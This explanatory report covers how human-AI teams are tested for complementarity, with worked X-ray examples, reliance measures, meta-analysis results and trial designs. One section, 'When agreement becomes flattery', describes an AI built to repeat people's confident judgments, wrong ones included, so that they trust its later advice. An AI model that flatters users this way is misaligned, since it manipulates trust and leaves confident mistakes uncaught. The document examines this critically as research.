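Suppose a person judges 100 cases, feeling confident in 50 and unsure in the other 50. The person gets 45 of the confident cases and 20 of the unsure ones right, for a total of 65. An AI is right in 80 percent of the unsure cases but disagrees with the person in 20 percent of the confident ones. Because of those disagreements, the person follows the AI in only 80 percent of the unsure cases and gets 36 of the 50 right, which raises the total to 81. If the AI never disagreed with a confident judgment, the person would always follow it when unsure and get 85 right in total. But if the AI agreed with the person about everything, the total would stay at 65.

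Amin and colleagues train two models, because a single model has trouble both agreeing with people when they are confident and correcting them when they are unsure. The first is a copying agent trained to match people's answers, mainly where they are confident. The second is trained to be right, mainly where people are unsure. The system usually can't observe how confident a person feels, so it shows the answer of whichever model is more confident in its prediction. The researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions, that using two models helps most when confident and unsure cases are about equally common and people are usually right when confident.

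They tested the design on pictures of everyday objects, which people recognize easily, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse. The table shows the share of pictures classified correctly.

| Adviser | AI alone | Person with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | (no AI) | 65.1% |
| Standard AI | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Agreeing model only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Correcting model only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
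| Switching between the two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Amin and colleagues report a gain of up to 9 percent over the standard AI. This is a relative gain, from 69.1 to 75.1 percent, or 6 percentage points. The gain over the single model trained for team accuracy is about 4 points.

The reason for the gain is less clear. Each of the two models is less accurate than the standard AI, as the researchers emphasize, but the combination is almost 13 points more accurate, and people might do better with any adviser that accurate. The researchers also stopped training all the models early, to leave room for the person to contribute, so the standard AI was weaker than it could have been. A fairer test would compare the switching system with a single AI that is also right 82.6 percent of the time.

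The switching system was also more accurate alone than with the person. In the terms introduced earlier, this is augmentation and not synergy.

### When agreement becomes flattery

The agreeing model is built to match the doctor's judgment, whether or not that judgment is correct, so a doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis will get the same diagnosis back. This looks to the doctor like an independent second opinion, but it mostly repeats the doctor's own.

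In Amin and colleagues' model this does no harm because confident people ignore the AI, but real people may not. A doctor who was about to order one more test might decide against it after seeing the AI agree. The design also does not try to catch mistakes that people make with confidence, which are some of the most important ones for a flagging agent to catch. The beginner who reaches for the knight, for example, may feel sure about the move.

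Whether this counts as manipulation depends partly on what people know. The purpose is benign, since the agreement is meant to make people accept good advice later, but the trust this builds has little to do with how good that advice is. A company could use the same method to make people over-rely on a poor correcting model. A useful check is whether the method would still work if users knew about it. People who know that an AI tends to repeat their own opinions have little reason to trust it more when it agrees with them.

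Amin and colleagues' tests cannot settle these questions because the people in them were simulated. The simulations used real data on how accurately people classify such pictures and how much they agree with each other, but a formula determined how the simulated people responded to advice. The results therefore show only what would happen if real people responded according to that formula.

The formula probably exaggerates the effect of agreement. Among the military medical staff described earlier, the correlation between trust and how closely an AI matched their priorities was only about 0.2. Steyvers and Mayer assume in their model, which is also untested on people, that redundant advice makes people less willing to listen. If so, frequent agreement would be a poor way to win trust.

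An AI could also stay silent when a person is confident and probably right. If silence doesn't count as disagreement, the person in the example with 100 cases would still get 85 right, and the AI would never have to repeat the person's own decision as if it were advice. It could speak up when it has strong evidence that a confident person is wrong. This would reduce trust somewhat under Amin and colleagues' formula, but it might prevent a serious mistake.

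## Testing whether the team decides better

A test of complementarity compares the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same cases. Many studies leave out the score for the AI alone, so they can show whether the AI helped the person but not whether the team did better than the AI.

### One hundred cases

Imagine a doctor checking 100 X-rays for broken bones. For each one, she records her answer, sees the AI's, and then gives a final answer. Later scans show which answers were right.

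| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | 100 | 77 | 23 |

The doctor alone was right in 65 cases (55 + 10) and the AI alone in 80 (55 + 25). Together they got 77 right. This is augmentation, because the team got 12 more right than the doctor alone, but not complementarity, because it got 3 fewer right than the AI alone.

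Both differences come from the 35 cases in which the doctor and the AI disagreed. The AI's advice led the doctor to correct 15 mistakes and abandon 3 right answers, a net gain of 12. She rejected 7 of the AI's wrong answers and 10 of its right ones, so she ended with 3 fewer right answers than if she had always accepted the AI's. To beat the AI, a person has to be right more often than wrong when overruling it. A doctor who always picked the better of the two answers would get 90 right.

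The same 35 cases can be used to measure reliance. The doctor over-relied on the AI in 3 of the 10 cases where only she was right (30 percent) and under-relied on it in 10 of the 25 where only the AI was right (40 percent). Some researchers report the successes instead, using two measures that *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines. Relative AI reliance is the share of the 25 cases where she switched to the AI's right answer (60 percent), and relative self-reliance is the share of the 10 where she kept her own (70 percent).

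Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of 22 recent studies used a cruder method, which counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. By that method, the doctor over-relied in 13 of 20 cases, or 65 percent, although she had made 10 of those mistakes before she saw the AI's answer. Her under-reliance falls to 10 of 80 cases, or 12.5 percent. These figures make her look too trusting, although she got more cases wrong by dismissing good advice than by following bad advice.

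Another common measure is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Here it is 18 of 35, or 51 percent, but the same fraction can go with very different team scores. If the doctor had made all 18 switches when the AI was right, the team would have scored 83 and beaten the AI. If she had switched in all 10 cases in which the AI was wrong and only 8 in which it was right, the team would have scored 63.

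A change that helps people accept correct advice can also make them worse at resisting wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples accepted correct advice more often than people who saw only which features of the case mattered. But they resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation.

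The doctor's first answers are a convenient measure of how well she decides alone, but she might answer differently if she had no AI to work with. In Noti and Chen's bail experiment, constant advice changed people's first estimates. A separate group that never sees the AI is a safer baseline.

### When a team can beat both partners

Complementarity requires the partners to make different mistakes. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) identifies two sources of these differences, information and capability. A doctor who can press on a wrist and ask where it hurts has information the AI lacks, and an AI that detects hairline cracks has a capability the doctor may lack.

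*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a proof from 2022 that complementarity is impossible if one partner is at least as good as the other in every kind of case. Suppose the AI is right for 90 percent of wrists and 70 percent of ankles, and the doctor for 80 percent of wrists and 60 percent of ankles. Choosing whom to trust by body part can't help, because the AI is better at both. If the doctor were right for 80 percent of ankles, the team could leave the wrists to the AI and the ankles to her. With equal numbers of each, it would get 85 percent right, versus 80 percent for either partner alone.

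The result depends on which kinds of cases the team can tell apart. The doctor might be worse than the AI on wrists overall but better on wrists that hurt in an unusual place. A team could use this only if it recorded where the pain is in addition to seeing the images.

### What the experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The effect sizes in the table are differences in performance divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 points, an effect of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

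| Comparison | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – when the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

On average, AI helped people, but the teams did worse than the better partner would have done alone. People either chose from a fixed set of options (decision tasks) or produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image (creation tasks). The difference in team performance between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but only 34 results came from creation tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance.

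Two tasks from one study illustrate how a team's accuracy can depend on whether the person or the AI is better alone. For spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the team 69 percent. For classifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent and the team 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler reason is that someone who gets 55 percent right on a question with two answers is hardly better than a coin toss, so overruling a more accurate AI will usually do harm.

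The average may make teams look slightly worse than they are, because each team is compared with whichever partner scored higher. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will often score higher by chance, which raises the baseline. The results also provide little evidence about other ways to work together. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and only three experiments assigned parts of the task to each partner in advance.

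Researchers can also combine judgments that people and AIs have made independently. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, which found that mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only AIs because people and AIs make different errors. So people and AIs can have complementary knowledge even when people fail to use the AI's advice.

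### Stronger models, similar results

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, including large language models. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone, with an average effect of 0.53, but worse than the better partner working alone, with an effect of −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because fewer than one in ten included a score for the AI alone.

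The loss looks larger than in the earlier review, but the intervals overlap and the tasks differed, so it isn't clear that stronger models make worse partners. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. That supports dividing the work, though those studies may have differed in other ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

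Part of the problem may be that experiments give people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that participants learned whether their answers were right in only 10. A typical experiment had one session of 30 cases and no practice. When the AI explained its answers and participants learned the results, the average effect compared with the better partner alone was 0.30, although the interval included zero. When participants got explanations but no results, it was −0.31. None of the studies randomly varied this feedback, so something else may explain the difference. Many real jobs also provide little feedback; a clinical officer, for example, may never find out what happened to a patient who didn't return.

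In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions ranging from science to detecting deception. The majority answer from several people was right 49.9 percent of the time, and the model's answer was right 68.9 percent. The best automatic rule for choosing between the two answers got 69.3 percent right, about four more of the 952 test questions than the model got alone.

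People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached about 78 percent accuracy. The actual rule used each side's confidence, but the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

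Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers to 122 questions it was unsure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's 37.7 percent. But the gain came mainly from questions the model had answered correctly. On questions it had answered wrong, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The participants were not experts, and experts might have caught more of the model's mistakes.

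These were short questions with known answers, the kind of task where people now have the least to add. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that the strongest models have overtaken human experts on many well-specified tasks, but that people are still better at working reliably over long tasks, solving novel problems and knowing how sure to be. Skill at a task doesn't guarantee good teamwork. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scored each of 19 models only on tasks it could complete alone, and even the strongest were far from perfect teammates. Their partners were other language models, so the scores may not apply to work with people.

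### What a copying agent must show

Two agents built to copy the same person can have the same overall match rate but differ in which decisions they match. Suppose a medic has made 100 choices between two options, and a panel considers 80 of them sound and 20 mistaken. One copy matches 76 of the sound choices and 4 of the mistakes. Another matches 64 of the sound choices and 16 of the mistakes. Both have a match rate of 80 percent, but the first would be safer to delegate to, and the second would be more useful for predicting the medic's mistakes. A test should therefore report agreement on sound choices separately from agreement on mistakes.

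As with the language-model stand-ins, testers should compare the match rate with how often the medic repeats their own choices, and with how often a copy of a typical medic matches those choices.

Testers should hold back whole types of situation from training, rather than a random selection of cases. If a copy has learned from 50 road accidents, testing it on a 51st tells us little about how it would handle a flood. Testers should also check the results for each group of patients separately. A copy that matches the medic for 90 percent of soldiers but only 60 percent of civilians still matches 87 percent overall if nine in ten patients are soldiers.

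Even perfect agreement with the medic's past choices would not show that the medic wants an AI to repeat them. One way to test this is to wait a few weeks and then show the medic decisions made by the medic, the copy and a copy of a different medic, without saying who made each one. If the medic endorses 85 percent of their own decisions, 83 percent of the copy's and 60 percent of the other copy's, the personal copy has done well. If all three figures are about 85 percent, the medic may approve of any reasonable decision. The medic should answer before learning how the patients fared, because a bad result can make a good decision look wrong.

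### What a flagging agent must show

The basic measures of a flagging agent are how many errors it helps people correct and how many right decisions it leads them to change to wrong ones. In the X-ray example, the doctor corrected 15 of her 35 errors and changed 3 of her 65 right answers to wrong ones. This is a net gain of 12 if both kinds of change matter equally. If losing a right answer does five times as much harm as correcting an error does good, the benefit disappears (15 − 5 × 3 = 0).

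Flags also take up the doctor's time, even when they change nothing. If the doctor spends a minute on each of the 35 disagreements, each net correction takes about three minutes. That is worthwhile if it prevents an untreated fracture, but perhaps not if someone with a more urgent problem is waiting.

Decisions that look better on paper also have to lead to better outcomes, and the Kenyan trial could not establish that they did. When outcomes are rare or slow to appear, a tester can at least have someone examine the patient independently, as the physicians in Nigeria did.

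Finally, testers should take the AI away and measure how well people do without it. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) mentions creativity research that recommends designing AI tools as "coaches" rather than "steroids", so that people don't do worse once the help ends. Because people improve with ordinary practice, this test needs a comparison group that worked without the AI over the same period, which the Norwegian colonoscopy study lacked.

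### Looking at how the team works

Two teams can have the same score for different reasons. One doctor may miss the AI's flags, while another reads them all but rejects the correct ones. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for finding such differences. It divides a team's work into attention, memory and reasoning, and adds the rules that coordinate them, called meta-coordination and governance.

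In a clinic, attention determines whether anyone notices a child's fast heart rate. Memory includes the treatment guidelines and the child's history. Reasoning turns these into a plan, and governance determines who has to respond to an alert and who may overrule it. The framework describes what people and AI tend to do well or badly in each function. For instance, AI can check every record without tiring but may be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar case.

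Gonzalez and colleagues recommend measuring how a team works, in addition to its accuracy and speed. Their examples include whether the partners pursue the same goal, how evenly they share the workload and how often they recover from errors. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object that the framework is neither formal nor prescriptive. It is better suited to diagnosing a team that performs poorly than to predicting which of two designs will do better.

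### From past cases to real use

Four designs can provide the evidence, and each leaves something out.

| Design | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | The AI's accuracy and the errors it would have flagged | How people respond |
| Silent running beside the person | The same, under current conditions | How people respond |
| Laboratory experiment | All three scores, and reliance | Real workload and consequences |
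| Randomized deployment | Effects on real decisions and outcomes | Usually, the AI alone |

Replaying past cases is cheap and puts nobody at risk. A hospital can run the AI on last year's cases and count how many known errors it flags. But the records may lack the outcomes of options that nobody chose. For example, they can't show what a detained defendant would have done if released. A language model may also have been trained on published test cases, which would make it look better than it is.

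In silent running, the AI assesses each new case but shows its answer only to the researchers. This shows how many flags it would raise on an ordinary day and whether it can handle unfinished notes. It also creates an ethical problem, because the AI may detect a dangerous mistake while there is still time to correct it. Researchers need to decide beforehand who will review such cases and when to step in.

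A laboratory experiment is the easiest way to get all three scores, because researchers can choose cases with known answers and let the AI answer them alone. They can also change one feature at a time, such as when the advice appears. But 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and 7 used a simulated AI. Hughes and Habli, who sorted 53 papers on human-AI teams by five types of team, also question whether findings about one type apply to another.

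Only a deployment shows what happens when people are busy and their decisions have consequences. Randomly choosing who gets the AI keeps the groups with and without it similar in other respects. These trials usually compare only those two groups, because hospitals will rarely let the AI treat patients alone. Running the AI on the same cases afterwards can give an approximate score for how it would have done by itself.

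A test result applies to the version of the AI used in the test. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, point out that updates, new tools and stored memories can change how an AI agent behaves, sometimes without its users knowing. A hospital that updates its AI should at least repeat the replay before relying on the old result.

### Randomizing people instead of cases

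The simplest trial would randomly assign each patient to care with or without the tool, but it could underestimate the tool's benefit. A clinical officer who learns from an alert in the morning may avoid the same mistake that afternoon with a patient assigned to ordinary care. Suppose the tool cuts an officer's error rate from 50 to 40 percent, and half of that improvement carries over to patients seen without it. The error rate for those patients falls to 45 percent, so the trial finds a difference of 5 points instead of 10.

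To prevent this, researchers can assign each officer to work either always with the tool or always without it, as they did in Kenya. The drawback is that patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each additional patient provides less new information. The usual formula for the number of patients needed, relative to a trial of unrelated patients, is:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

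Here *m* is the number of patients per officer, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results of one officer's patients are. It ranges from 0, when they are no more alike than those of other patients, to 1, when they are identical. With 100 patients per officer and ρ = 0.02, the design effect is about 3, so a trial with 100 officers and 10,000 patients provides only as much information as about 3,400 unrelated patients.

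Having each officer see more patients does little to solve this. If each of the 100 officers saw 200 patients, the trial would be as informative as one with about 4,000 unrelated patients. If 200 officers saw 100 patients each, it would be as informative as one with about 6,700.

Randomizing officers can still require fewer patients than randomizing patients. If half the effect spilled over to the control group, the measured difference would be halved, and detecting it would take about four times as many patients as with no spillover. A design effect of 3 from randomizing officers would only triple the number. If a fifth of the effect spilled over, randomizing patients would take about 1.6 times as many, fewer than randomizing officers, but it would still understate the benefit.

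Officers without the tool can also learn from colleagues who have it. Assigning whole clinics to one group or the other would reduce this but leave even fewer units to compare. Researchers can check whether the problem is serious by running the tool silently in the comparison group. In the first Kenyan study, officers without the tool kept triggering red alerts about as often as before, so they had probably not learned much from their colleagues.

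### When a person has to decide

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a person should be involved if always following the AI would give better results. One answer is that law or ethics may require it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. In such cases, using the AI alone isn't an option, so the main question is whether people decide better with it than without it. By that standard, the team that read 77 X-rays correctly is a success.

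The AI's own score is still worth knowing because it helps show how many errors the requirement adds. Three more errors in 100 cases may be acceptable in return for a doctor who can explain the decision and answer for it. Twenty more would be a strong reason to improve the advice and the training, or to reconsider the requirement.

Complementarity can also be a misleading goal where no rule requires a person to be involved. Ferrario and colleagues point out that it only compares the team with the person alone and the AI alone. A team that gets 40 of 100 cases right achieves complementarity if the person alone gets 30 and the AI 35, while a team that gets 97 right fails if the AI gets 98. No team can beat a perfect AI. A good overall score can also hide worse results for one group of patients, and it doesn't measure the effort involved. Ferrario and colleagues would treat complementarity as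 one sign that a team is reliable, alongside evidence such as results for each subgroup and monitoring after deployment.

Judging a team only by its accuracy is also a problem when a person has to make the decision. If the doctor in the example accepted every answer from the AI, the team's score would rise from 77 to 80, but she would no longer be deciding anything, and her relative self-reliance would fall from 70 percent to zero. The National Academies committee warns that people have trouble monitoring complex automated systems, and says people need to be able to predict what the AI will do and control it in time. Gonzalez and colleagues want people to sign off on consequential decisions, but their approval offers little protection if they can't recognize a mistake.

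Where the law requires human judgment, a test should therefore check that people still catch the AI's errors. Real cases provide few chances to check this. The AI was wrong and the doctor right in only 10 of the 100 X-rays, and with a better AI there would be even fewer such cases. Testers can add simulated cases with deliberately wrong advice without putting patients at risk.
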